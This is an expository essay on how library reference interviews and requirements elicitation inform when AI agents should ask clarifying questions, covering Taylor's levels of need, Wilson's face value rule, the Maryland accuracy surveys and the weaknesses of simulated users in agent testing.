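# What Library Reference Interviews and Requirements Engineering Teach About Clarifying Questions from AI Agents

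## What people ask for and what they need

A clarifying question is any question meant to find out more about what a person needs. Suppose a client asks a software company to add an "export button" to its accounting program, and the company builds one that saves whatever is on the screen as a spreadsheet. The client needs a monthly report for an auditor, covering the whole month and laid out the way the auditor wants it. The button works but is nearly useless to the client, though nobody lied or made a technical mistake. The client asked for a button because that is the sort of thing people ask programmers for, and didn't explain the problem it was meant to solve.

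This request is underspecified because it leaves out something the company needs to know to do what the client wants. The auditor's layout is an implicit requirement, something the client wants but has not said. One question, such as what the client planned to do with the file, would probably have led the client to mention the auditor. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much effort it takes and how much trouble building the wrong thing would cause. Librarians and software analysts have worked on this problem for decades, and people who build AI agents now face it too.

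### The reference interview and requirements elicitation

In a reference interview, a librarian talks with a library user before, during and after a search to find out what the user needs. *Definitions of Reference* (2021), from the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a professional body of American librarians, defines reference work as using expertise to help with an information need. It lists the interview as the way to learn what the user wants to find.

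*Conducting the Reference Interview* (Ross, Nilsen and Radford, 2019), a manual for library staff, puts the average interview at three to five minutes. In that time the librarian tries to learn what the user wants to know, what they will use it for, how technical the material can be, what format they want, when they need it and how much work they are willing to do. One of the manual's examples is a student who asks for "information about a classic novel" but hopes for a short plot summary rather than the novel itself, because a book report is due that day.

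RUSA's 2023 behavioural guidelines, which a library blog reprints in Chinese and English as *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024), offer some reasons why the student does not simply ask for a plot summary: people ask what they think a library worker can answer, what they feel comfortable telling a stranger, or what they can put into words at that moment. Ross, Nilsen and Radford add that users follow the rules of ordinary conversation, in which it is rude to talk at length about oneself, although an interview works only if they do. Robert Taylor, who in 1968 described the levels a need passes through before it becomes a spoken request, called the librarian's task one of the most complex acts of human communication.

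Some requests need no interview. The manual prints a seventeen-second exchange that the researcher Patricia Dewdney recorded in a library. A user asks where the city directory is, and the librarian checks that she means the local one and hands it over. The manual leaves it to the reader to decide whether the librarian should have asked more, and the recording doesn't contain enough to tell. The user may have wanted only the directory, or she may have wanted an address that it doesn't list. Deciding whether to ask more is hard mostly because the request sounds the same in either case.

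Requirements elicitation is the part of software development in which an analyst questions clients to find out what a system must do and for whom, and writes down the answers. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, define the work as "seeking, uncovering, acquiring, and elaborating requirements for computer based systems", and point out that the field speaks of eliciting requirements rather than collecting them because part of the work is discovery. The client may not know the requirement until somebody asks. Misunderstandings are harder to correct here than in a library, where a librarian who brings the wrong book can fetch another. An analyst who misunderstands causes a team to build the wrong thing, and the client pays for rework, which means finding and correcting whatever was based on the misunderstanding.

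### AI agents and three ways to respond

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A coding agent asked for an export button would read the program's files, write the code, run the tests and report that the button is ready, possibly while the client is away.

An agent can ask a question in the chat and wait for the reply. Some agents also have a tool that pauses the work and shows the person a question with a few options to choose from. The tool is convenient, but it favours questions whose possible answers the agent can list in advance, and an agent would have been unlikely to list "it is for our auditor" as an option.

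Librarians, analysts and agents can respond to an underspecified request in the same three ways. They can ask a clarifying question, state an assumption and proceed ("I took this to mean the current screen, saved as a spreadsheet"), or proceed without noticing that anything is missing.

Stating an assumption is often a good compromise because the client doesn't have to wait. But the client then has to spot the error, and the statement helps only if it concerns the point that was misunderstood. The client with the auditor might read the sentence about the current screen, find nothing wrong and approve. A statement about purpose ("I assume this is for your own records") would have worked better.

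Librarians do something similar when they repeat a request in other words so that the user can correct it. In *Are We Getting Warmer?*, Radford and Connaway (2007) call this verification, one category in their scheme for classifying clarification in library chat services. In one of their transcripts, a librarian types, "OK so it sounds like you want to protest the election results." The scheme also distinguishes conversations in which nobody clarified anything from those in which nothing needed clarifying, such as a request for a particular court form. Anyone who counts clarifying questions has to make this distinction, because a low count is a fault only when the request left out something the librarian needed to know.

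Between these cases, an agent may notice a gap in the request but pick an interpretation without telling the client. For the client, this is the same as the agent not noticing, and testing only the finished work does not reveal which happened.

### Kinds of question

People answer an open question in their own words, such as "What should the export contain?" A closed question asks for a yes, a no or a choice among given options, such as "Do you want a spreadsheet or a PDF?" Librarians use both, and RUSA expects them to use both to negotiate the user's need, according to its *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, approved in September 2025. A closed question quickly settles a point that the questioner knows is unclear, but it cannot reveal that an auditor is involved unless the questioner has thought of auditors.

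An open question can still miss what the client needs. "What should the export contain?" lets the client answer at length but keeps the conversation on the export. In *Neutral questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) proposed asking neutral questions, which are open questions about the person's situation, what they are missing or how they will use the help, such as "What will you do with the file once you have it?" They reasoned that people look for information to make sense of a situation in which they are stuck, so a librarian who knows the situation and the intended use can judge what would help. The proposal grew out of thirteen years of research on how people seek information, but it is an argument from theory. Whether librarians who ask neutral questions give better help has to be tested separately.

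A probing question builds on what the person being interviewed has just said. If a client mentions that the auditor keeps sending the files back, the analyst might ask, "What does she say is missing?" A questionnaire written in advance could not have included that question, because the analyst has to hear about the returned files before asking it.

The librarian or analyst asks the follow-up question last, after giving the answer, to check whether it met the need. They might ask a question such as "Did the auditor accept the file?" Librarians use the term "follow-up" for this final check, though in everyday speech it means any further question. The check can reveal a misunderstanding that every earlier question missed. By then the work exists, so correcting it requires another search in a library or rework in a software project.

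### How researchers study questions, and where each method is weak

In an unobtrusive test, researchers or their helpers pose as clients and bring a prepared request to a reference desk or chat service, where the staff do not know they are being studied. The staff therefore behave as they normally do, and the researchers know the right answer because they wrote the request. But the testers don't need the information they ask for. A tester follows a script, holding back a detail and giving it up as soon as the librarian asks, whereas a real user may be embarrassed, in a hurry, or unaware that the detail matters.

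Transcript studies use real clients, and chat services made them much easier. As Pellegrino (2004) explains in *Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual (“Chat”) Reference*, a chat transcript holds everything that passed between the two people, while a written record of a conversation at the desk loses tone and gesture. Readers of a chat transcript still have to infer what the client needed, and whether the client got it, from remarks like "thanks, that's great".

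Pellegrino ran into this when she looked at chats from the North Carolina State University Libraries to see whether open questions went together with successful interviews. The users sounded so satisfied that she had to add a category of "ambiguous success". She found no correlation, but this is only weak evidence against the standard advice to ask open questions, because a difference is hard to detect if nearly everyone sounds satisfied. Librarians may also save open questions for hard requests, which would hide any benefit.

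Laboratory experiments deal with the problem of hard requests by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning who asks which questions. A difference in the results is then probably due to the questions. But these experiments are less realistic, because the participants are often students, the client's problem is invented, and nobody will have to use the software afterwards.

Tests of AI agents often replace the client with a simulated user, a language model that has the missing information and answers the agent's questions. Recruiting real people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes. But *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus. If the simulated user's persona or dialect changes, the agent's score can change while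 the agent stays the same.

Researchers now know fairly well how far simulated users differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated users as too uniform and cooperative. They give complete information early, show no genuine uncertainty, and quietly change course when the agent makes a mistake, where a person would object. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, the comparison covered 31 simulators, 451 real participants and 165 tasks, and many of the simulators created an "easy mode" for the agent. The survey also describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on real conversations to play the user. AI assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic users.

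These faults can bias research on clarifying questions in different directions. If a simulated user tells everything at the start, the agent has little left to ask about, so asking looks less useful than it is. Asking looks more useful than it is when the user is never unsure, because every question gets a good answer. A simulated user who does not object to errors is a poor test of stating an assumption and proceeding, since that approach relies on the user to object if the assumption is wrong. It is hard to say which fault matters most, but a lot probably depends on how firmly the test's designers tell the model to hold information back.

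The error is also larger for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were particularly poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and that the gap grew with age. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested three sets of checks on deliberately distorted simulators. None of the three detected a simulated user that gave one chosen agent kinder feedback, though this favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranking.

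### Four conditions that may differ for an agent

A finding about librarians or analysts may depend on circumstances that an agent does not share. Four of these are important enough to check in each of the cases ahead: how valuable the questioner's time is, how much effort rework takes, how many conversations happen at once, and who answers the questions.

A five-minute interview with a professional takes five minutes of paid staff time, and other people may be waiting. An AI agent can produce a question in seconds for almost nothing, but the client needs as long as before to answer it. An agent that asks freely therefore saves the professional's time but not the client's.

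Rework can take a human team weeks, but an agent may be able to rebuild the export in an hour or less. A quick first version can then be a way to ask users whether it is what they meant. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and it can still be undone, and rebuilding a report doesn't undo sending the wrong version to the auditor.

A librarian at a desk has one conversation at a time. Chat made it possible early on to serve several users at once. Pellegrino listed this among chat's attractions for library managers, but added that nobody had yet convincingly documented how well it worked. An agent can run in hundreds of copies, which shifts the strain to the one person who receives all their questions.

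The person who answers a librarian's questions is usually the one who needs the information. One exception is the imposed query, which someone asks on behalf of the person who came up with it. Such exceptions may be common with AI agents. An agent's question may reach a manager who has never spoken to the auditor, an employee who went home two hours ago, or another agent that is only passing the task along. In a test, it reaches a simulated user whose instructions contain the answer. A question that works well for someone who knows the answer can do harm when the recipient has to guess, because the agent may mistake the guess for a requirement.

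## Taylor's interviews with special librarians, 1967–1968

Robert Taylor, who directed the Center for the Information Sciences at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, wanted to know how librarians find out what people want when those people can't describe it themselves. Some people believed that nobody could explain how experienced librarians did this, but Taylor interviewed the librarians to find out. *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1967) reports on these taped interviews, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had no fixed list of questions. He wanted to hear in the librarians' own words what they try to learn from a user, how the arrangement of the library's files affects the conversation, and what kinds of answer users will accept. In 1968 Taylor published a shorter account as a journal article, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*,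 which is the version librarians still read.

Taylor interviewed only special librarians and information specialists, who work for companies, laboratories and government agencies. In the 1967 report he thanks ten professionals by name, from places such as the RAND Corporation, Bell Laboratories and the Federal Aviation Agency. They are probably the people he interviewed, though he never says how many there were.

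Taylor studied only special libraries because long conversations with users were most likely to be worthwhile there. People bring special librarians substantial questions and usually have some idea of what would count as an answer. Special librarians also do the searching themselves, so they have to understand the question. Public and academic libraries have too few staff for this, and part of their librarians' job is to teach people to search. One interviewee said that users still apologised for interrupting when they came to the desk, because the libraries they grew up with had never offered this sort of help.

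### Four levels of need and five filters

Taylor described four levels that a need passes through on its way to the reference desk:

1. The visceral need may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction, which the person probably couldn't put into words.
2. The conscious need is a mental description of an area of doubt. If the person said it aloud it would ramble, and at this stage people often talk to a colleague.
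3. The formalized need is a clear, concrete statement of the question, whether or not a library could answer it in that form.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person presents it to the library, recast to suit what they think the library can deliver, such as a particular book or report.

The levels have no sharp boundaries between them. A librarian usually hears the compromised need first and tries to work back to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, before planning a search. If the user thinks of the librarian as a colleague, the conversation can start at one of those earlier levels.

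In one of Taylor's examples, a request for a copy of the trade magazine *Aviation Week* turned into work on a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. He gives this case only half a sentence, so the details below are imagined. Suppose the user is an engineer at a company that sells mainly to the military, and he has felt for some time that the company is missing something. When his manager asks for ideas, he has a loose notion that airlines are buying a lot of equipment and that the company could sell them some. If a colleague pressed him, he could ask which equipment the airlines will buy over the next five years, and from whom. But he thinks of the library as a place to get magazines, not to take a question like that, so he asks for *Aviation Week*.

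To trace the engineer's request back to the proposal, the librarian needs five kinds of information, which Taylor called filters. The first is the subject, meaning whether the engineer wants one article, this issue, or anything about the airline business. The second is his motivation, which is the proposal. The third is his personal background, including how much he knows about airlines, whether he has used the library before, and whether he is asking on behalf of a vice president.

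The librarian must also fit the request to the library's files. They may have no heading for "what airlines will buy", so the librarian might have to search traffic forecasts and manufacturers' reports. Taylor counted the librarian's memory of who knows what as one of the files, and a colleague who used to work for an airline could be more useful than any document. The last filter is what the engineer will accept as an answer, which may range from one good article if he has half an hour to a full search if he has a month. Librarians work through the filters in roughly this order, but one remark can settle several of them, as when "It's for a proposal due on Friday" gives both the purpose and the deadline.

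### Why people can say why

Taylor thought the question of motivation was probably the most critical of the five, and most of his interviewees felt strongly that a search depended on it. He reasoned that people often can't define what they want but can explain why they need it. The engineer would struggle to tell the librarian exactly what he needed on commercial aviation, because he hadn't worked that out, but he could say at once what he was working on.

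In two more of Taylor's examples, the request changed just as abruptly. A request for an address from a directory became a search on moulds, and a question about whether a certain place existed became a search on rat repellents. The directory request could have begun like the seventeen-second exchange about a city directory that Dewdney recorded.

Some users know what they want and lack only the right word for it. One interviewee told Taylor about a man who asked for material on "contact terminals". The librarian guessed spring terminals, then soldered ones, and the man's corrections revealed that he meant wrapped ones. Closed questions worked well here, and the wrong guesses did no harm because the man could recognise them as wrong. The librarian could make sensible guesses only because of practical experience in radio engineering.

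Nicholas Belkin's idea of an "anomalous state of knowledge", from 1980, helps to explain why these two cases call for different questions. People in this state recognise that something is missing or doesn't fit in what they know, but generally can't specify what would put it right. Belkin separated two obstacles, linguistic and cognitive, which Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven describe in *Right answers to wrong questions* (2025). People facing the linguistic obstacle know what they want but not how to ask for it, while those facing the cognitive one don't know what information would meet their need. Offering a choice of terms helps with the linguistic obstacle, but does little for people who can't tell which choice is right. A question about their situation, like the neutral questions that Dervin and Dewdney later proposed, serves them better.

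Taylor also contrasted commands with questions. A command is a request for a particular item, or a particular combination of subjects, that the person has already decided will meet the need. The library delivers the item and the process ends, with the user satisfied "by definition". A question describes an area of doubt, and it can change as the person learns more. Anyone who gives a command assumes that they know exactly what they want, how the library's files work, or both. Taylor thought that people were sometimes right about what they wanted but seldom knew how the files worked.

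Most instructions to AI agents are commands. "Add an export button" names the item, so a button that saves the current screen satisfies the instruction. The client with the auditor would have done better to say something vaguer, such as "our auditor keeps asking for monthly figures and I don't know the best way to get them to her".

Taylor also suggested that a computer could ask library users what they intended to do with the information. He had in mind something like ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum had recently written that held simple typed conversations. He expected the program to get little from the replies beyond a few useful terms, but he thought having to answer might make people define and limit their own question. He didn't test this, but if he was right, a clarifying question can be worth asking even when the one asking it barely understands the answer.

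### How much the interviews can support

Taylor's interviewees described their own practice from memory, and he didn't watch them work or speak to the people they had helped. The account of the contact terminals, one of the most detailed in the article, contains the word "probably" four times, and the librarian wonders whether the man used the term "contact terminals" at all.

Taylor didn't count anything either, so we can't tell whether one request for *Aviation Week* in three leads to something larger, or one in three hundred. A librarian will remember the request that became a company proposal and forget the people who just wanted to read the magazine. Taylor admitted that there were no quantitative data on these conversations and doubted that anybody could produce them at the level he was working on. He wrote that each of the five filters still needed data, analysis and testing.

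The second part of the study has a different weakness, since it relies on about twenty Lehigh undergraduates' reports of their own searches. Each student looked for something they wanted to know and used the library at some point. All of them asked another person for help. Most of their questions had no answer in any single book or paper, and one student assembled an answer from seven places in the same book. Another wanted to know how a particular Philco amplifier worked inside a computer memory unit. When he ran out of material, he asked how to analyse amplifiers of that type in general.

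Taylor thought these searches resembled the conversations at the reference desk, in that the question changed as information came in. But he had told the students in advance that their questions might change and asked them to record any changes, which primed them to notice changes. The student with the amplifier also changed his question because he could find nothing more in the library. He may well have still wanted to know about the Philco model, so his new question looks more like a new compromise than a better understanding of what he needed.

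The four levels have even less to do with the interviews. Pikas (2007) points out in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* that Taylor had already listed them in an earlier paper, where he credited them partly to another author. Pikas reviewed the 1968 article as evidence and found that it gave too little information to judge the methods. Taylor doesn't explain how he chose the participants or analysed what they told him. Pikas still thinks every library student should read the article.

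Tyckoson (2015), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, a tribute that reuses Taylor's title, found more than 1,000 citations of Taylor's article in Google Scholar and reports another researcher's finding that the four levels are the part people cite most. Tyckoson also writes that Taylor created the levels from his interviews and the students' reports. This is an easy mistake to make, because Taylor's article presents everything together. The levels are better read as a hypothesis about how requests form. The filters have somewhat more evidence behind them, since they summarise what experienced librarians said they try to find out. Neither the levels nor the filters can show that users get better answers when librarians ask questions. Later surveys in Maryland measured the effect of asking.

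### The case for taking requests at face value

Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who taught in the library school at Berkeley, thought librarians usually shouldn't ask about people's purposes. In 1986 he proposed what he called the face value rule: "information requested is information wanted". A librarian following this rule may ask questions to clear up the wording of a request, such as which of two towns called Springfield the user means, but doesn't look for a different request behind it. Morgenstern, a library student, quotes this rule and a second one, the purpose rule, in *Journal Article Review* (2009), which compares Wilson with one of his critics.

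The purpose rule starts from the fact that people who ask for a source usually want the information in it for some further purpose. Taylor would have agreed and asked about the purpose. Wilson thought this justified an interview only where the librarian has "special reason to suspect ignorance or incompetence about sources". He argued that users may have good reasons for keeping their purposes private, and that a librarian who insists on hearing them may put people off. For example, someone looking up divorce law or the symptoms of a disease might prefer to get the book without explaining why.

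In other work, according to White's *Patrick Wilson* (2019), Wilson treated wants as psychological states and needs as facts about means and ends. In this sense, people need a piece of information if they would make a worse decision without it. They can be wrong about what they need, but a librarian has to understand the decision to correct them. Wilson also distinguished between a consultant, who knows a subject well enough to understand a person's purpose and advise on it, and an aid, who can only use catalogues and carry out instructions. He thought most librarians were closer to aids. This suggests that a librarian who asks about someone's purpose may learn something private and have little use for it.

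Wilson and Taylor therefore disagree less than they seem to. Taylor's interviewees included people with technical training who had worked alongside their users for years, so they could make good use of the answer to "What is it for?" Wilson's argument is strongest at a public desk, where the librarian and the user are strangers. An AI agent is probably closer to a consultant in many subjects, which weakens the argument from ignorance, but the user's wish for privacy remains.

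The obvious objection to the face value rule is that some requests are misleading. Buckland (2008), in *Reference library service in the digital environment*, repeats a well-known case in which a user asked a library, "Can birds fly?" but wanted to know whether an airline would allow a pet bird on board. Wilson might have replied that such an odd question gives the librarian a reason for doubt, which his rule allows. That seems fair, but an engineer's request for *Aviation Week* would not seem odd, so the librarian would have no such reason to doubt it.

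Catherine Ross, who co-wrote *Conducting the Reference Interview*, argued in 2003 that librarians should hold an interview in almost every reference transaction. According to Morgenstern's summary, Ross cited research by Dewdney and Michell in which about 40 percent of users did not ask for exactly what they needed. Librarians often say they are too busy for interviews, and Ross answered that an interview saves time overall because the librarian doesn't search for things the user never wanted.

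Whether asking everyone saves time depends on more than the 40 percent of requests that are misleading, because people making the other 60 percent have to answer questions too. Asking everyone saves time on average if *c* is less than *p* × *d* × *w*, where *p* is the share of misleading requests, *d* is the chance that a question exposes the problem, *w* is the time lost on a wrong search and *c* is the time the question takes. With *p* at 0.4, and assuming that the question works half the time, asking saves time if the question takes less than a fifth of the time lost on a wrong search. A half-minute question would therefore save time if a wrong search wastes more than two and a half minutes, which seems likely.

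So Ross is probably right about time, at least for short questions. But this doesn't answer Wilson's point about privacy, since a user might be willing to spend half a minute at the desk and still not want to say why they are there.

### Clear requests for the wrong thing

Wilson's rule relies on the librarian noticing a reason for doubt. Kilian and colleagues studied requests that give no such reason, because the person states clearly what they want but is mistaken about what their task requires. In December 2016 and January 2017, the researchers interviewed eight women who worked at Munich Airport's information desks and had more than 120 years of experience between them. The interviews averaged about an hour and twenty minutes.

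One of them described passengers who ask, "Where is Iberia?" The clerk sends them to Iberia's counter in area D. But some have an Iberia ticket for a flight operated by another airline, Vueling, whose counter is a further seven or eight minutes' walk away. Under an earlier arrangement of this kind, between Air Berlin and Alitalia, it wasn't unusual for people to miss their flight.

The clerks solve this by asking where the passenger is flying. Iberia flew from Munich only to Madrid, so a passenger who says "Barcelona" reveals the mistake without knowing it. A question about the wording would not have helped, because the passengers did mean Iberia. Asking about the destination is a short form of Taylor's question about purpose. It works even when people are wrong about what they need, as long as they know what they are trying to do and the clerk knows which airline flies where.

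Some passengers resented the question. The clerk said they wanted help but didn't want to say where they were flying. Wilson warned about much the same thing, though privacy seems to matter less here. People who believe they have asked a simple question expect a quick answer. Passengers were more willing to reconsider when their mistake visibly blocked the search. One traveller asked for directions to his hotel and realised it was in Berlin when the clerk couldn't find it in Munich.

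Kilian and colleagues sorted the mistaken requests into three main types. Seven of the eight clerks described requests with the wrong content, such as those that asked for irrelevant information or left out essential details. One woman asked about "a plane coming from the USA" on a day when about 17 were due. Seven described requests that came too early or too late, such as asking for the gate before checking in. All eight described requests that should have gone to somebody else.

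These figures count clerks, so they don't show how common such requests are. Another weakness, which Taylor's study shared half a century earlier, is that professionals recalled their most memorable users and nobody interviewed the users. An airport has fixed procedures, which make it fairly easy to say that a request was wrong. In a software project or a research library, the professional may be the one who has misunderstood the task. The researchers also found similar requests about programming and cooking on question-and-answer websites, so the problem isn't limited to airports.

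They conclude that what people believe they need can be an unreliable basis for helping them with a task, and that designers of search systems should start from the task and what it requires. They criticise systems that ask clarifying questions only when the request is unclear, because "Where is Iberia?" would never trigger one. They also say that librarians' handbooks concentrate on the user's need and ignore the task. This is a little unfair to the tradition that began with Taylor, whose interviewees routinely asked about the task. The airport study adds a reason to ask about it even when the request is clear.

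Sometimes the clerks didn't have to ask. If a passenger with suitcases wanted gate D22, the clerks could see that the passenger hadn't checked in. An AI agent can look for similar signs in a client's files before it asks anything. In the export button case, a folder of reports that the auditor had sent back would have been a strong hint, if the agent knew enough about audits to see what was wrong with the reports.

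## Training librarians to ask: the Maryland surveys and the Ontario field experiment

Taylor's interviewees were sure that asking people what they were working on helped, but none of them had to show that their users got better answers. In 1981 several library administrators in Maryland asked the state's Department of Education to help them measure how well their reference staff performed. Dyson (1999), in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*, describes the surveys that followed. After a pilot in five library systems, the department ran an unobtrusive test across the state in 1983, and 22 of Maryland's 24 public library systems volunteered for it. Testers posing as library users put the same 40 questions to each of 60 branches, half in person and half by telephone, for a total of 2,400 inquiries. The questions were moderately difficult, and the librarians answered about 55 percent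 of them correctly.

In the Maryland surveys, accuracy depended much more on how the individual librarian dealt with the user than on the library's resources. Accuracy did not correlate with a large collection, enough staff or a quiet desk, which librarians had traditionally credited for good answers. It did not correlate with the length of the conversation either.

In Maryland, quiet branches did no better than busy ones, which casts doubt on some librarians' claim that they are too busy to hold interviews. It also suggests that an AI agent won't necessarily ask good questions just because it has plenty of time.

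### What the accurate librarians did

Jardine (1995), in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, quotes a short list of the behaviours that best predicted success in Maryland: skill in negotiating the question, interest in it, comfort with it and, perhaps most important, following up. The state's trainers made a checklist of such behaviours and called them the Model Reference Behaviors. The Ohio Library Council's *Module 3*, part of an online course for library staff, has a checklist of the same name, which is probably close to Maryland's:

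- **Approachability:** smile, make eye contact and greet the person.
- **Comfort:** speak in a relaxed tone and go with the person to the shelves.
- **Interest:** give the person full attention and make attentive comments.
- **Listening:** let the person finish, then paraphrase and clarify.
- **Inquiring:** ask open questions and verify the request.
- **Searching:** try more than one source, keep the person informed and offer referrals.
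- **Informing:** speak clearly, cite the source and check that the person understood.
- **Follow-up:** ask whether this completely answers the question.

Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published the 1983 results in 1985. They reported that librarians who made no attempt to find out more about a question almost never answered it correctly, while those who did were right 62 percent of the time.

This evidence for asking is weaker than it looks, because the figures don't fit the overall result. Gers and Seward found negotiation in only 49 percent of the encounters. If librarians answered 62 percent of those correctly and almost none of the others, the total would be about 30 percent. For the total to reach 55 percent, the librarians who didn't negotiate must have been right almost half the time. Perhaps "almost never" describes a smaller group, such as encounters in which the tester held back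 a necessary detail. In that case the finding is nearly true by design, because librarians couldn't have succeeded without asking.

The figures for follow-up questions do add up. Librarians who asked something like "Does this answer your question?" answered correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who didn't. Only 12 percent asked, so the weighted average of the two rates is 55 percent, which matches the overall rate of correct answers.

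The follow-up question probably doesn't explain all of that 24-point difference, since a librarian who remembers to ask it may be more careful throughout. The testers could also recognize a wrong answer, whereas someone who came in to find out a city's population and hears the wrong number will usually say thank you and leave. A follow-up question is more likely to reveal that the librarian correctly answered the wrong question. The client with the auditor couldn't have checked the program's code, but could have said whether the auditor would accept the file.

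### Three days of training and a colleague to help

Dyson blamed wrong answers mainly on librarians who lacked skill in these behaviours or didn't use them consistently. The department designed a three-day workshop, with assignments before it and between the days. Participants practised on real users' questions, taking turns as librarian, user and observer. More than two hundred staff from fourteen library systems attended.

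The designers knew that people often drop what they learn in a workshop once they are back at work, so they gave participants the checklist and an action plan, and asked managers to coach them. The most important measure was peer coaching, in which two or more colleagues agreed to help each other apply the new skills. A new way of talking feels awkward at first and may not work immediately, and a colleague's encouragement can help someone keep practicing.

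Much of this effort went into keeping up a habit. A developer can give every copy of an AI agent the same instruction without peer coaching, but the agent may still not recognise when to ask, or may fail to think of a useful question.

The department surveyed the same 60 branches again. Librarians it had trained answered more than 77 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for those it hadn't trained. Dyson attributes the difference to the training.

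The survey can't quite establish that, because the department did not assign staff to the training at random. A library system that releases people for three days probably has managers who care about reference work. Dyson reports that supervisors in the best-performing libraries supported the behaviours, and that several libraries wrote them into job descriptions. Such managers might have got better results than others even without the workshop. The untrained librarians also scored about five points above the statewide figure for 1983, so something besides the workshop may have raised scores.

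The training probably helped, although the 17-point difference between the two groups may overstate how much. Richer libraries may have sent more people, but that is a weak explanation for the difference, since the size of the collection and the staff hadn't predicted accuracy. Two more surveys brought the total to more than 11,000 questions. In 1994 the lowest-scoring system did better than the highest-scoring one had in 1983, though much else in the libraries may have changed over those eleven years.

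Even if the training caused the whole improvement, we can't tell how much of it came from asking questions. The trained librarians were also supposed to try a second source when the first one failed, which could raise accuracy without any clarification.

### The 55 percent rule and its critics

The Maryland result of 1983 was close to what other researchers were finding. In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure proposed the "55 percent rule", that reference librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of factual and bibliographic questions. Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, reviews the study behind it. Library science students posed as users in 26 public and academic libraries and asked 390 questions that government documents could answer. Staff answered 241 (62 percent) correctly. Hernon and McClure arrived at 55 percent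 by combining this result with those of earlier unobtrusive tests, which ranged from 50 percent upwards. Their own 62 percent was at the top of the range.

In 20 percent of the wrong answers, the librarian said "don't know" and ended the conversation. In 15 percent, the librarian claimed that the library had no suitable source, and in 64 percent, the librarian gave wrong information. By this count, about one in four times a student asked a question, the librarian told them something false, and a real user would often have had no reason to doubt it.

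The rule became a cliché among librarians, and some of them objected that accuracy on factual questions was too narrow a measure. Many people at a university reference desk want advice on how to research a topic, and a request like that has no single correct answer. Joan Durrance proposed asking instead whether the person would go back to the same librarian. In a study she reported in 1989, library students posed as users, and between 60 and 64 percent said they would. They were most willing to return to librarians who had begun with an open question, though more librarians began with a statement or a closed question.

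In the autumn of 1993, Jardine asked real users of the university library at Albany, New York, Durrance's question of whether they would return to the same librarian. Of the 100 people who completed her questionnaire, 99 said they would. Ninety-four said the librarian had answered their question satisfactorily, but fewer than three quarters of those 94 were "very satisfied" overall. People who got an answer but were less than very satisfied gave the librarian lower marks for traits such as friendliness and interest. Jardine concluded that satisfaction depends on more than getting an answer.

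That seems right, but a result of 99 out of 100 makes it hard to distinguish good service from bad. The librarians knew about the survey, and a student behind the reference desk handed out the forms. Above all, users can't report errors they haven't noticed, so someone who gets a wrong figure from a friendly librarian will still be happy to come back.

Brenda Dervin, whose research led to neutral questioning, had a deeper objection to tests of accuracy. In *From the Mind's Eye of the 'User'*, Dervin (1992) points out that they compare the answer with the question, using a standard that somebody else has set. She accepted that such tests were sometimes relevant. But they take the question as given, so an engineer who asks for *Aviation Week* and gets it counts as a success, even if the engineer should have asked for something else.

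### Situation, gap and use

Dervin thought of information as something a person makes sense of at a particular moment. On this view, two people who ask for the same thing may need different help, and so may one person who asks twice. Neutral questions are meant to bring out the difference, and Dervin and Dewdney gave samples for the situation, the gap in the person's understanding and the use:

- **Situation:** "Tell me how this problem arose", or a question about what the person is trying to get done.
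- **Gap:** "What seems to be missing in your understanding of X?", or simply what the person wants to know about it.
- **Use:** "How are you planning to use this information?", or a question about what the ideal help would look like.

The librarian doesn't have to ask them in that order. Most people open with a topic, and it is more natural to talk about that before asking how the problem came about.

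*Virtual Reference Interviewing and Neutral Questioning* (Cowgill, Feldmann and Bowles, 2008) reprints a textbook example in which a patron asks where to find information on travel. If the librarian asks whether they would like a travel guide, they say "I guess so" and are sent to the shelf of guides. If the librarian asks what sort of travel information they have in mind, they say they are going to New York next month and get a guide to New York. If the librarian asks how they will use the information, they explain that they want to know which plays will be on so that they can order tickets, and a printed guide would be no use for that.

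The example shows the idea clearly, but the traveller's answers are invented. A real traveller might have mentioned the plays when asked what sort of information they wanted, or answered "for a trip" when asked how they would use it.

Another of their examples shows how much a client's request can differ from the need behind it. A client in a chat asks for a copy of a Van Gogh painting of a girl with ruffled hair, and the librarian asks what the client is hoping to find. The client already has a copy and wants to paint the picture for a daughter who looks like the girl, but the copy gives the dimensions in centimetres and the client needs them in inches. The librarian can convert the dimensions without finding a picture.

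Librarians didn't naturally ask this way. Chi-Shiou Lin (2010), who introduced the method to Taiwanese librarians in an article also called *Neutral Questioning*, cites a 1978 study of 336 interviews in four public libraries, where 90 percent of the librarians' questions were closed and only 8 percent clearly open. Lin also cites research by Ragnar Nordlie from 2000, in which about 30 percent of what users said concerned their purpose or intended use, but only 6 percent of the librarians' questions did. Patrick Wilson worried about librarians who insist on hearing people's purposes, but Nordlie's figures suggest that many people are willing to talk about them anyway. The figures might also mean that librarians had less need to ask.

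Between 1981 and 1986 Dervin, Dewdney and Catherine Ross taught neutral questioning to more than seven hundred librarians. Some objected that it was unnatural, slow and intrusive, and useful only when people plainly couldn't explain what they wanted. These librarians also worried about uncovering a need too complicated for them to meet. Dervin and Dewdney granted this last point. They replied to the complaint about intrusiveness that an open question lets users decide how much to tell. They also suggested that librarians ask themselves whether they were afraid of the user's embarrassment or their own.

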